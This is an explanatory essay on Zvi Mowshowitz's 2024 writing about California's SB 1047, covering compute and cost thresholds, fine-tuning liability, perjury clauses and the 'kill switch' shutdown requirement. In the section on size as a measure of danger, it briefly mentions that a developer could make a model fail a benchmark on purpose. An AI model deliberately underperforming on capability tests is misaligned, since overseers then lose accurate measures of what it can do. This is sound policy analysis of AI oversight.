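# Zvi Mowshowitz's 2024 posts on California's SB 1047: objections, amendments and "reasonable care"

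## The bill and Mowshowitz's explanations of it

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have placed safety duties on the developers of the most expensive AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced it in February. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

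According to the official digest of the final text, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol (SSP) before training a large model. An SSP is a plan for testing the model and managing the risk that it leads to a disaster. The developer would also have needed a way to shut the model down promptly, and could not have released it while an unreasonable risk remained. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. Developers would have had to report safety incidents to the state Attorney General, who could have sued over violations. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047*, a short explainer from August 2024, adds that companies would have written their own protocols, with wide discretion over the tests, and would have had 72 hours to report an incident.

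These duties applied only to "covered models", which the final text defined as those trained with more than 10^26 FLOP (arithmetic operations by a computer) at a computing cost above $100 million. Earlier texts defined the term differently. The duties were meant to guard against "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from a model that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other equally grave harms counted too.

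Much of the dispute was about models modified by someone other than their original developer. Some developers release open-weight models, often loosely called open source, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A user can fine-tune such a model by training it further to change what it does. Under the bill, the original developer could remain responsible for the resulting derivative model.

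A few other terms appear only in certain versions of the bill. The spring texts offered a limited duty exemption, which released a developer from most duties if it could reasonably judge that a covered model lacked hazardous capabilities. Until August, the bill also created a Frontier Model Division, a state office to issue guidance and receive developers' filings, and required developers to give "reasonable assurance" against critical harm, meaning high but not absolute confidence. The test then became "reasonable care", the negligence-law standard of the caution an ordinarily prudent person would use. The two sides also argued over pre-harm enforcement, which is legal action against a developer before any harm has occurred.

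### How Mowshowitz worked

Zvi Mowshowitz writes *Don't Worry About the Vase*, a newsletter of long weekly round-ups of AI news. Between February and August 2024 he also published at least six pieces on SB 1047, most of them based on his own reading of the bill's full text.

In *Guide to SB 1047* (August 2024), Mowshowitz explained the bill before answering its critics. He quoted the clauses at length so that readers could check him and put them into ordinary English. He then twice condensed the duties that apply before training, reducing them to laying out reasonable safety procedures in advance and later carrying them out. He next took up thirty of the critics' points, each under its own heading. He labelled nine of them false claims and called three at least partly moot because the legislature had since changed the relevant clause. He treated fifteen as objections and answered them, and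 he refused to count the other three as objections, including the complaint that the bill had the wrong people behind it.

A claim that Mowshowitz labels moot may have been right about the text its author had read. Some of the claims he labels "false" are forecasts. For example, he gave that label to the worry that fine-tuners might coordinate to stay below a threshold, though he also called it a reasonable worry to raise. He answered that a court would see through the trick, which may be right but can't be confirmed by reading the bill.

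### The versions of the bill

The bill's text kept changing while Mowshowitz was writing about it. LegiScan's *CA SB1047* and *Votes* record the bill's course up to July 2024, and a Tech Policy Press tracker covers later events.

| Date (2024) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 February | Wiener introduces the bill in the Senate |
| 20 March to 30 April | Four rounds of Senate amendments (the spring text) |
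| 16 May | The Senate Appropriations Committee approves the bill with further amendments |
| 21 May | The Senate passes the bill, 32–1 |
| 5 June | Amendments after the bill reaches the Assembly |
| 18 June to 3 July | Two Assembly committees approve the bill with further amendments (the summer text) |
| 15 August | The bill goes to the Assembly floor with another set of amendments |
| 28 August | The Assembly passes the bill, 49–15 |
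| 29 August | The Senate gives final approval, 29–9 |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes the bill |

The last two vote counts appear in two releases from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Tech Policy Press lists slightly different counts, 48–16 and 30–9, but the outcomes are the same. Newsom called the bill well-intentioned but objected that it did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, according to IAPP's *Last minute legislative decisions shape California's AI privacy regimes* (2024).

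### February: the dispute with Dean Ball

Mowshowitz's first post, *On the Proposed California SB 1047*, was partly a reply to the policy analyst Dean Ball. In Hyperdimensional's *California's Effort to Strangle AI* (February 2024), Ball had argued that the bill would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models" and would force developers to prove safety before they had trained anything. Mowshowitz went through the bill section by section, judged it a good-faith effort with some loopholes, and then addressed Ball's points in turn. He thought at most three existing models could plausibly count as covered: GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Claude. He saw the provision on showing safety before training as only an escape clause, since a developer who could not do so could train the model anyway and show it was safe afterwards.

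Ball answered a week later in Hyperdimensional's *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*. He granted that he should have written "new open-source foundation models", meaning the large base models on which other people build. He stood by his claim about training, and the bill's text supported him. It gave developers who could not certify safety beforehand nine duties to meet before training began, starting with cybersecurity and a shutdown capability. The ninth was to refrain from training at all if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Mowshowitz had written that, unless he was missing something, no one was telling developers they could not train. He had missed the ninth duty, which Ball had quoted in his original article. Mowshowitz's own notes on the section list several of the other duties, so he had read that part of the bill, but he seems to have overlooked it when responding to Ball.

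Mowshowitz and Ball were answering different questions about which models the bill would cover. Mowshowitz counted the models that existed in February 2024, while Ball worried about those that startups would be able to build a few years later, as computing power became cheaper and training methods improved.

These disputes rested on a disagreement about how to read any bill. Mowshowitz complained that critics of AI regulation wrongly assume the state will enforce every law exactly as written and without common sense. Ball replied that he knew of no other practicable way to analyse a proposed law, especially on a subject with so little case law. He said courts do narrow statutes, but only after somebody has paid for a lawsuit, which young companies often cannot afford. He added that if officials are going to use discretion, it matters a great deal who those officials are. Ball's argument seems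 strongest against Mowshowitz's predictions of what a sensible judge would do, but it has no force against the answers that simply point to a clause.

### May to August

By the end of April the argument had spread well beyond two newsletters. The blog Marginal Revolution published an email, *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill*, in which Ball (2024) wrote that developers would have to guarantee under penalty of perjury that their models had no hazardous capability. More objections followed on Twitter and Substack after a disputed claim that the legislature was fast-tracking the bill.

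Mowshowitz responded to that wave with a question-and-answer post on 2 May, two days after the Senate amendments of 30 April. He had asked on Twitter for objections, and he tried to address every one he received. He thought some were helpful. He attributed others to a failure to read the bill or to understand how law works, and others to a wish to release powerful models without any safety requirements. He warned that he would make mistakes of his own in a post of that length.

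Mowshowitz thought the bill needed two main repairs. First, it set no limit on how much further training another company could do on a derivative model while the original developer stayed responsible. Second, to decide whether a model had made a harm easier to cause, the bill compared a criminal who had the model with one who had no covered model at all, a comparison that would make less sense as covered models became common. *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?* (May 2024), a shorter version he wrote for the magazine *Asterisk*, raised the same two problems and concluded that, with some changes, the bill would be "mostly excellent" at what it was trying to do.

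*SB 1047 Is Weakened* (6 June 2024) is a much narrower post, responding to the amendments made the day before. Mowshowitz compared the old and new wording clause by clause, leaving out other people's reactions so that he could publish quickly and give readers a clean reference point. He called the bill "severely weakened" and blamed industry lobbying and false claims about its contents. Still, he welcomed most of the changes as clarifications and considered one a big fix. He noted that this change was close to the one he had proposed for derivative models, but did not say that his post had caused it.

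Mowshowitz's June post was out of date within two weeks, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for the 18 June hearing, proposed another substantial rewrite of the bill. The analysis also supports one of his recurring complaints, that people misunderstood the bill. It describes the bill as the object of "commentary, consternation, and misconception" and devotes a page to correcting claims about it.

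The Guide followed on 20 August, five days after the last major amendments, when Mowshowitz believed the bill's final form was probably known. It mainly explained what the law would do in practice, in a short version and a long one. In late August he added a round-up of positions on the bill. OpenAI opposed it and wanted federal rules instead, and *The Economist* also opposed it. The *Los Angeles Times* editorial board and Elon Musk supported it, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had written that its benefits probably exceeded its costs. Mowshowitz declined to argue the merits again there and referred readers to the Guide.

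### His verdict, and who he thought should disagree

Mowshowitz called the bill "severely weakened" in June, but in August, after further concessions, he called it "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get". He explained the change by arguing that the amendments had reduced the bill's costs by much more than its benefits, so the ratio of benefit to cost had improved. He defended the bill against people who found it too harsh, although he would have preferred a stronger one and believed the risks justified it. As early as February, his main worries had been loopholes and weak enforcement.

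Near the end of the Guide, he names what he considers three good reasons to oppose SB 1047 and prefer no bill. A person might believe that future AI will not cause or enable catastrophes. They might object on principle to nearly all regulation, or nearly all regulation of technology, and see no danger here great enough to justify an exception. Or they might think the benefits of AI models are worth letting companies go ahead even when they have been negligent and a catastrophe is likely.

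Few people would endorse the third reason as he words it, and he more or less challenges his opponents to do so. He then briefly adds that someone could also think the costs of compliance are far higher, and the benefits far lower, than he does. He says most arguments of this kind rest on misreadings, but admits he could be wrong.

That last position deserves more space than Mowshowitz gives it, since it is close to Ball's. Ball disagreed profoundly with him about existential risk, so the first reason applies to Ball in part. The second does not, because Ball says in his rebuttal that he supports reporting requirements for frontier models and mandatory safety standards in particular industries. His case against SB 1047 was largely about the problems this law would cause once officials and litigants began using it. Somebody who thinks AI could be dangerous and accepts some regulation can hold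 that view without having misread the bill.

### How readers received the posts

The most prominent endorsement came from the blogger Scott Alexander. In Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* (May 2024), he said he began as a sceptic, credited Mowshowitz with the closer reading, and concluded, "It's actually a pretty good bill." He urged readers to read either the *Asterisk* article or the longer May post, and offered to bet against predictions that big AI companies would leave California.

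Alexander's list of reasonable objections is longer than Mowshowitz's two repairs. It includes the rule against starting to train a model that might prove unsafe, which Mowshowitz had overlooked in February. Alexander thought the legislature should clarify that rule. He also raised the possibility that courts and officials would stretch the law over the years beyond its original intent. He supported the bill anyway because it seemed to him better written than most.

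The Future of Life Institute listed the Guide as further reading in August, next to the bill itself and one other explainer. In *In Support of SB 1047* (2024), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson sent readers to one of Mowshowitz's posts for the details and mentioned that Mowshowitz had written a great deal more, "strongly in support". This praise came from people or groups who took the risks seriously, and both Alexander and Aaronson wanted the bill to pass. Ball, the exception, recommended the newsletter to his subscribers in an article that described Mowshowitz as "consistently thoughtful and probing" but "unambiguously wrong" about training.

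## Whether the bill reached startups, and whether founders risked prison

Opponents of SB 1047 warned startup founders that the bill would apply to them and could send them to prison. Both warnings depended on the bill's definition of a covered model, which the legislature rewrote several times.

### From "or" to "and"

The spring text of the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It also covered smaller models likely to do as well on standard benchmarks as a model trained with that much computing power in 2024.

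The performance test would have covered more models each year, as training methods improved and smaller models reached the 2024 level of performance. Mowshowitz defended this in his May post, arguing that the FLOP number only approximated dangerous capability and that a smaller model with the same abilities could do the same damage. He accepted that by 2027 the test might apply to many more companies.

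A test like that covers some models that pose no serious danger. The limited duty exemption dealt with these false positives. A developer could claim it by certifying, for instance, that its model would be no more capable than one that already had an exemption. The March version called this a "positive safety determination", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024). A developer who made an honest mistake could stay within the law by reporting it within 30 days and taking the model out of operation until it met the other requirements.

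An amendment on 5 June changed the "or" to an "and" and replaced the performance test with a cost test. A covered model now had to exceed 10^26 FLOP and also use computing power worth more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Mowshowitz called this the "Big Flip", and it was his main reason for saying that the bill had been weakened. The law would now loosen over time instead of tightening. Each year $100 million buys more computing power, and developers get more capability out of each unit of it, so the most capable model outside the law would keep improving. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) describes this as the purpose of the change, since smaller companies would be able to build advanced models as computing got cheaper.

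The exemption reassured Mowshowitz somewhat. He thought anyone training on $100 million of compute in 2026 would be behind the leaders and could have claimed an exemption anyway, so escaping the definition saved them only a little paperwork. Less than two weeks later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) proposed abolishing the exemption. The committee quoted the California Chamber of Commerce, which complained that developers had to judge a model's capabilities before training it, but could only discover them through training. The committee also thought it made little sense to treat models above the threshold as inherently risky and then excuse some of them. Without the exemption, only the threshold could screen out harmless models, so the $100 million floor mattered more than Mowshowitz had supposed.

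The committee's amendments also let a state body change the FLOP number starting in 2027. According to the California Legislature's digest, a late version gave this power to the Government Operations Agency, subject to a board's approval. No agency could change the $100 million figure, which would rise only with inflation. In the Guide, Mowshowitz mentions an informal survey in which only about a quarter of people were confident of this.

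### What 10^26 FLOP costs

Whether the cost test made any immediate difference depends on the price of computing power. A rough calculation, independent of either side's figures, can start from Nvidia's H100 chip, which performed about 4×10^14 useful operations a second in a large training run in 2024. At that speed, 10^26 operations take 2.5×10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that comes to $139 million.

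Mowshowitz used lower figures of $70 million, or $110 million on rented A100s, an older Nvidia chip. He credited them to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, whose *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024) tried to work out what the American and European compute thresholds would mean in practice. On the assumptions above, a cost of $70 million would require a price of about $1 an hour, or chips that did twice as much useful work. Mowshowitz expected the cost to fall below $100 million during 2024 and declared the FLOP requirement effectively dead. At $2 an hour, the cost was still above $100 million, so the requirement still mattered.

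| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 FLOP | Training compute above which a model is covered |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $69 million | 1.44×10^26 FLOP (the cost test decides) |
| $1.44 | $100 million | 10^26 FLOP (the two tests coincide) |
| $2.00 | $139 million | 10^26 FLOP (the FLOP test decides) |
| $3.00 | $208 million | 10^26 FLOP (the FLOP test decides) |

Newer, faster chips raise the hourly rental price at which the two tests coincide. If a chip does two and a half times as much useful work as the one above, that price is $3.60 instead of $1.44. A rental price from 2026 is therefore not much use unless we also know the chip's speed.

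Mowshowitz wrote in the Guide that lowering the FLOP threshold would do nothing, because the dollar floor would still apply. That is true only if 10^26 FLOP costs less than $100 million, which he was very confident would be the case by 2027. If the price were still $2 an hour on the same chips, the agency could bring in some extra models by lowering the threshold to about 7×10^25. But each of those models would still have used more than $100 million of computing power, so he was right that the agency could not extend the law to cheap models, which was what worried people most.

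### The a16z letter

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI companies, sent Wiener a long letter on 2 August 2024 in reply to one of his. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) called the $100 million threshold "largely meaningless", arguing that even early-stage startups routinely had higher training costs. As evidence, it said that many AI startups, including several it had funded, had raised well over $100 million to pay for training.

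The bill applied to models that met certain thresholds, not to companies that had raised a certain amount of money. The definition then in force, from the 3 July amendments, had both the FLOP test and the cost test, as the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) explained at the time. The cost test counted only the market price of the computing power used to train one model. A startup with $300 million might spend it on salaries, several smaller models and serving its customers, and never train a covered model. The firm noted that well-funded AI startups spend most of their money on compute, so a company that put most of a very large funding round into a single model could cross the threshold, but it didn't name one that had.

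Anjney Midha, a general partner at the firm, had raised a related problem in June in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024). He asked whether the $100 million included data, researchers' salaries, earlier training runs and human feedback. The June text had already partly answered this, because it counted only the cost of computing power, which excludes data and salaries, but it was less clear about earlier runs. Midha also predicted that the threshold would soon cover many more models, since better algorithms would let smaller models match the abilities of a 10^26 FLOP model. This was a fair objection to the performance test, which the legislature had deleted two weeks before his interview appeared.

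The letter's claim about "shifting" thresholds is more plainly mistaken. The firm counted three existing models above 3×10^25 FLOP, where there had been none 16 months earlier, and expected the number of covered models to at least triple within a year. But 3×10^25 was the threshold for fine-tuning a model that was already covered, and a new model had to pass 10^26. The firm also appealed to Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computing, but cheaper computing makes it easier for a model to stay under a dollar threshold.

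Andreessen Horowitz had better support for its claim that training runs were growing quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, has projected how many models will exceed various compute thresholds, and concludes that regulators will have to either cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold. A dollar floor that rises only with inflation slows the growth in the number of covered models but doesn't stop it, because developers' budgets have grown much faster than inflation.

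The firm also argued that compliance would favour big companies, which have "armies of lawyers", over startups that must hire outside counsel. Mowshowitz replied that the bill applied to Big Tech and not to "Little Tech", and that Amazon, OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. His first point is stronger, because a company can oppose a law that hurts its smaller rivals even more. Fixed costs would matter somewhat for a company just above the bill's threshold. Mowshowitz used his own very lightly traded prediction market to put the chance of an audit costing less than $500,000 at 81%, and thought auditing was unlikely to exceed 1% of a model's training compute costs. Three annual audits at $500,000 each would be 1.5% of $100 million, which is above his estimate but still small.

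He answered academics much as he had answered startups, saying that no university would spend $100 million on a training run. The bill could affect them only indirectly, if a developer held back a dangerous model they wanted to use. He called the prediction that startups would leave California "obvious nonsense" and offered to bet against it. Most startups had no duties under the bill that they could escape by moving, and if a developer didn't release a model openly, a startup in Texas would have to go without it too.

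This doesn't address the companies that would have had duties under the bill. Andreessen Horowitz argued that a developer could avoid the burden by moving, because the bill contained no requirement that a developer do business in California and courts presume that a state's law stops at its borders. Mowshowitz had been more careful in May, allowing that a few smaller companies might leave in later years if they wanted to train covered models, couldn't reasonably comply and could escape the law by leaving. He thought they would be a tiny fraction of the state's software industry.

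In the Guide, Mowshowitz accused a16z and Meta of leading a "deeply dishonest campaign" to knowingly spread false information about the bill. In an earlier letter, a16z had rejected Wiener's description of its claims as fearmongering and misleading, and said it was raising substantive concerns in good faith, based on the plain text of the bill. Some of what the firm wrote was wrong. Besides the mistaken threshold, Brookings singles out its claim that the bill covered fine-tuning "regardless of training costs", which misread the definition of a developer. None of this shows that a16z knew its claims were false, and the Guide offers little evidence on that point.

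### How many developers crossed the line

In June, Mowshowitz wrote that the amended bill would apply only to "a handful of big companies". Leading developers rarely publish how much computing power they used to train a model, so any count of models above the bill's threshold of 10^26 FLOP relies on estimates. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* had identified over 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, but that is a tenth of the threshold, and one developer can account for several models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five of the top frontier developers, but they were selected for study, so that number doesn't show how many developers the bill would have covered.

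Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, against $433 million in all of 2023. The 2026 figure works out to more than $100 million a day, but much of it went on experiments and on running models for customers, so it can't simply be compared with the cost of one training run. Still, a company with a small fraction of Anthropic's budget could now afford to train a covered model. "A handful" was a fair description of the number of covered developers in 2024, but it has probably become less accurate since. Andreessen Horowitz seems to have been right that the number would grow, but most people wouldn't call a company that spends $100 million on computing power for a single model a small business.

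### Perjury

The claim that founders risked prison came from the bill's penalty of perjury for false certifications. The March version required developers to certify a positive safety determination under that penalty. By the summer the bill had dropped the exemption based on this determination, but developers still had to certify, under penalty of perjury, filings that described the harms a covered model might cause and the risk that their safety protocol wouldn't prevent them. According to Brookings, the startup accelerator Y Combinator promoted the idea that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software".

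Perjury in California requires a person to willfully state that something is true while knowing it is false. An honest forecast that turns out to be wrong isn't perjury, and a founder whose company never trained a covered model would have had nothing to certify.

Andreessen Horowitz made a more careful version of the argument. It granted that perjury is generally a deliberate act, but pointed out that officers would be swearing to matters of judgment, such as the likely size of a disaster. Even if nobody was ever convicted, officers might fear prosecution for leaving out a remote possibility. Their lawyers would then tell them to list every risk they could think of, which would make the certifications less informative.

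Mowshowitz relied heavily on the rarity of perjury prosecutions. In his May post he cited 300 to 400 federal perjury prosecutions a year, out of more than 80,000 criminal cases. He added that California had nine convictions in 2022 for perjury, contempt and intimidation combined, none of them in the Northern District, which includes San Francisco. The Northern District is a federal court district, so the California figure appears to be federal too. Perjury under SB 1047 would have been a state crime, which county prosecutors bring in state courts, and his numbers leave those cases out. His statistics therefore don't establish that prosecutions are rare, though he may well have been right, and Brookings agrees with him.

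The rarity of perjury prosecutions also doesn't remove the worry about selective prosecution. Brookings mentions a fear that an "ambitious prosecutor" could use the perjury clause against a developer. The AI policy advocate Brian Chau had similarly warned in the spring of "selective weaponization". Mowshowitz answered Chau's claim that a paperwork mistake would be a felony, but not this warning. His own description of perjury law somewhat supports the concern, since he wrote that many people commit perjury all the time and that prosecutors mostly ignore it unless they are really angry. When many people break a law and few face charges, prosecutors can largely choose whom to pursue. A developer's main protection was that the state would have to prove a knowing lie.

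The August amendments, many of which followed Anthropic's suggestions, removed the perjury clause. Brookings reports that the state's ordinary civil liability for lying in official documents replaced it. The bill then had no criminal penalties, so later warnings about prison applied only to earlier versions.

### Size as a measure of danger

Some critics accepted that the bill covered only large models and objected to that. Midha compared training compute to the amount of steel in a car, which is some guide to the car's size but not much of a guide to what it can do. He wanted rules for people who misuse models and no liability for those who build them.

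Mowshowitz answered in the Guide that compute and its cost were the best available proxies for danger. They only determined who had to run tests, and the tests then examined what the model could do. He thought a law that used benchmarks to decide who was covered would be easy to game, because a developer could make a model fail any particular benchmark on purpose. He added that a very early version had relied on checking capabilities and that critics had "rightfully" attacked it. These arguments are in tension with his earlier posts, which called the spring performance test highly reasonable in May and regretted its removal in June.

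Using size to decide who runs the tests is a good answer to the complaint that large models may be harmless, but it means nobody has to test small models, even though some may be dangerous. The Assembly committee acknowledged this problem. It thought a model trained with 10^25 FLOP might one day be capable of critical harm, and noted that if cheap models became dangerous, the legislature might have to change the cost threshold itself.

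In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) gave this gap as one of his main reasons for rejecting the bill. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be "equally or even more dangerous" than the ones it covered, and that regulating only the largest could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" whenever a large system performed them.

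In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz went through Newsom's veto message line by line and didn't believe it. Weeks earlier Newsom had worried about the bill's chilling effect, and Mowshowitz thought a lower threshold would have made a veto more likely. He suspected Newsom vetoed the bill because of lobbying, presidential ambition or a real fear of harming the industry. Mowshowitz had seen only one person, Dean Ball, take even some of Newsom's words as genuine.

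Mowshowitz replied to the objection about basic functions that the bill restricted no functions at all. He said a developer had to determine whether a model was safe to release, and after that was "in the clear". That overstates the case, since his own Guide lists annual audits, annual reviews and incident reports that continue after release. He argued more convincingly against regulating uses instead, because people can quickly turn a general-purpose model to almost any task. A ban on certain uses would also hardly deter a criminal or a hostile state that has downloaded the weights. He expected such rules to burden small companies far more than SB 1047 would have.

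Mowshowitz may be right to doubt Newsom's motives, but small models could still be a problem. He had made much the same point himself in June, when he complained that the $100 million floor would leave increasingly capable models outside the law. If Newsom meant what he wrote about small models, the remedy was a broader bill, closer to the spring text than to the one he vetoed.

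## Open-weight models: fine-tuning, shutdown and blame for harm

The thresholds determined which developers had duties. Other people can change a model once its developer releases the weights, so the legislature also had to decide how long the original developer would remain responsible for it.

### When a modified model becomes someone else's

The spring text set no limit on how far somebody could change a model before it stopped being a derivative of the original. It counted any modified or unmodified copy as a derivative and excluded only "an entirely independently trained artificial intelligence model". The 5 June version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) shows this old wording next to the new.

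In May, Mowshowitz used an invented company, Acme, to illustrate the problem. Acme takes Llama-3 400B, the largest of Meta's open-weight models, and adds 10^27 FLOP of training to produce "Acme-5", a model as capable as people then expected GPT-5 to be. Meta used a little under 4×10^25 FLOP to train Llama, so Acme would have done more than 25 times as much training. Acme-5 would still have counted as a derivative, so Acme would have had no duties and Meta could have been responsible for Acme's work. If Llama itself was not a covered model, as seems likely from its FLOP count, nobody would have been responsible.

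Several critics had noticed the same problem. The AI researcher Quintin Pope pointed out that someone could build a dangerous model on top of any open model, however harmless. Another critic argued that a developer might not even be able to release untrained weights. Mowshowitz presumed that courts would reject such absurd results, but saw no reason to risk it. He proposed that responsibility pass to the new developer once the added training exceeded 25% of the original computing power or 10^26 FLOP, whichever was lower.

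The legislature changed the rule three times after that. The table shows how much additional training would have moved responsibility to the fine-tuner, for a model at the bill's threshold and for one ten times larger.

| Rule | Original model of 10^26 FLOP | Original model of 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Spring text | No limit | No limit |
| Mowshowitz's proposal | 2.5×10^25 | 10^26 |
| 5 June (25% of the original) | 2.5×10^25 | 2.5×10^26 |
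| Summer text (fixed figure) | 3×10^25 | 3×10^25 |
| August text (fixed figure, and over $10 million) | 3×10^25 | 3×10^25 |

The June rule, which Mowshowitz called "The Big Fix", lacked his absolute cap, so the developer of a 10^27 FLOP model would have been responsible for modifications using up to 2.5 times the covered-model compute threshold. The June text also required developers of open models to give fine-tuners enough information to calculate the 25% line. The fixed figure in the summer text solved both problems.

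The fixed threshold did not address small modifications. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which proposed it, doubted that an original developer could guarantee a model's safety against so much fine-tuning. Leaked specifications suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text). OpenAI's own guidance said fine-tuning began to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about one 65-millionth of that amount. The committee proposed letting regulators revise the threshold as evidence came in.

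### The $10 million floor

In the summer 2024 text of SB 1047, the $100 million threshold applied only to a model's initial training. In July, the law firm Orrick (2024) described the fine-tuning threshold in terms of FLOP alone. Andreessen Horowitz was therefore right on 2 August that fine-tuning had no dollar threshold, but wrong to conclude that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. A fine-tuner became a "developer" only after using 3×10^25 FLOP. Below that, the duties stayed with the company that had trained the original model.

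The August amendments added a floor of $10 million, which no agency could change. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, presented this as further protection for open source. He also explained that only a fine-tuner's own training counted toward the threshold, since an open model might already have had an unknown amount of fine-tuning before its release.

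A fine-tuner now had to meet both the FLOP and dollar thresholds, and at 2024 prices the FLOP threshold was much harder to reach. At the chip speed and $2 hourly price used earlier for 10^26 FLOP, 3×10^25 FLOP costs about $42 million, while $10 million buys only about 7×10^24 FLOP. The state could therefore have lowered the FLOP threshold by three quarters before the dollar threshold made further cuts pointless. That would have given duties to fine-tuners spending between $10 million and $42 million, and relieved the original developers of responsibility for those fine-tuned models.

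Mowshowitz's view in the Guide that lowering the FLOP threshold for fine-tuning would change nothing depended on a forecast that 3×10^25 FLOP would cost less than $10 million by January 2027. At the lower prices he had quoted in June, it would have cost $21 million, so the price had to fall by about half. At the $2 price, it had to fall by three quarters. Either might have happened, but the bill didn't guarantee it. He was right to reject the more alarming claim that regulators could set the threshold arbitrarily low, because the $10 million floor prevented that.

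Mowshowitz could have cited the bill's final text as stronger support for his answer about fine-tuners who coordinate to stay below the threshold. It defined a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", and it counted a person who fine-tuned a model beyond the threshold as a developer.

The same text appears to contain a serious drafting error. The version the California Legislature passed defined a derivative to include a fine-tuned copy if the fine-tuning used no more than 3×10^25 FLOP and cost *more* than $10 million. Read literally, this excludes the cheap fine-tunes everybody had been arguing about, unless they fell into another category, such as a combination with other software. Mowshowitz and the bill's sponsors clearly understood the original developer to remain responsible for them, and a court might have agreed. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) records another amended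 version on 22 August, two days after the Guide, so Mowshowitz may not have seen this wording when he wrote.

### The "kill switch"

Before training a covered model, developers had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of it. Critics said this would ban open-weight models, since developers cannot shut down copies on other people's computers.

The bill's spring text required the shutdown of all copies and derivatives on machines "within custody, control, or possession of a person". Mowshowitz argued in May that this phrase would be pointless if the bill meant every copy in the world, so it must exclude copies that other people had downloaded. His reading was sensible, but the text didn't specify which person, and every downloaded copy is in somebody's possession.

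On 5 June the legislature replaced "a person" with "a nonderivative model developer or a person that operates a computing cluster". It also excluded models that people had obtained under a licence available to anyone without negotiation, the kind of licence most open releases use. Mowshowitz called any remaining complaint "Obvious Nonsense". The California Chamber of Commerce still found the exclusions "unnecessarily difficult to interpret", and the Assembly committee rewrote the clause two weeks later.

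The rewrite brought back some of the confusion because it listed "a covered model" without qualification but limited derivatives to those "controlled by a developer". Andreessen Horowitz concluded that developers had to be able to shut down every covered model, whether or not they controlled it, which is a fair reading of the first phrase alone. But the summer text also classed an unmodified copy of a covered model as a derivative, so the shutdown requirement applied to downloaded copies only if the developer controlled them. The committee had certainly meant to exclude downloaded copies, and wrote that the open-source community could "rest easy".

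The shutdown requirement in the August text finally referred to "a covered model controlled by a developer". *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned explainer of that version, confirms that developers had no duty to shut down released copies that other people were running. The Guide was right to call the claim about a ban a misunderstanding or a fabrication as the bill then stood, but people who had worried about the spring or summer wording deserved a milder answer.

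Mowshowitz went further and called the limit a "special exemption" for open models. The final clause applied to every developer, so a company whose closed model had been stolen wouldn't have had to shut down the thief's copy either, but in practice open-weight developers gained the most. He thought the limit left a gap in safety, because an emergency that required shutting a model down would be just as serious if the model was open. He accepted the gap because the alternative was to forbid open-weight releases.

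Andreessen Horowitz raised two objections to the shutdown duty that didn't concern downloaded copies. The first was that developers would have to build a switch into every model, because they couldn't know before training which ones the bill would cover. That seems weak, since a company about to spend $100 million on computing power generally knows it. The second compared the switch to a backdoor in encryption, which hackers can use as easily as officials. Mowshowitz granted that a hacker, a foreign state or a panicking executive might trigger a shutdown. He wanted safeguards and a quick way to restart, but judged that being unable to turn an AI off was far more dangerous. The committee's version allowed developers to put the switch in the hardware running a model, so the model needed no hidden off-command.

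The firm's best point was that businesses relying on a model might suddenly lose access to it, because the summer text let the Attorney General ask a court to order a model's full shutdown or deletion. Calvin notes that the August amendments no longer named those remedies. The amendments also required developers to consider possible disruption to critical infrastructure when shutting a model down. Courts could still issue injunctions, so the risk to customers was reduced but not eliminated. A business running its own copy of an open-weight model would have been largely safe from it.

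### Harm that would have happened anyway

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, a model had a "hazardous capability" under the spring text if someone could use it to cause one of the listed harms and would have found this "significantly more difficult" without any covered model. A capability that appeared only after fine-tuning also counted.

Pope feared that ordinary crime alone would make any leading open model fail the bill's test for harm. The FBI estimated that internet crime did about $12.5 billion of damage in 2023. If 5% of criminals used the most capable open model, they would do about $625 million of damage with it, which exceeds the bill's $500 million threshold, even if the model had made their crimes no worse.

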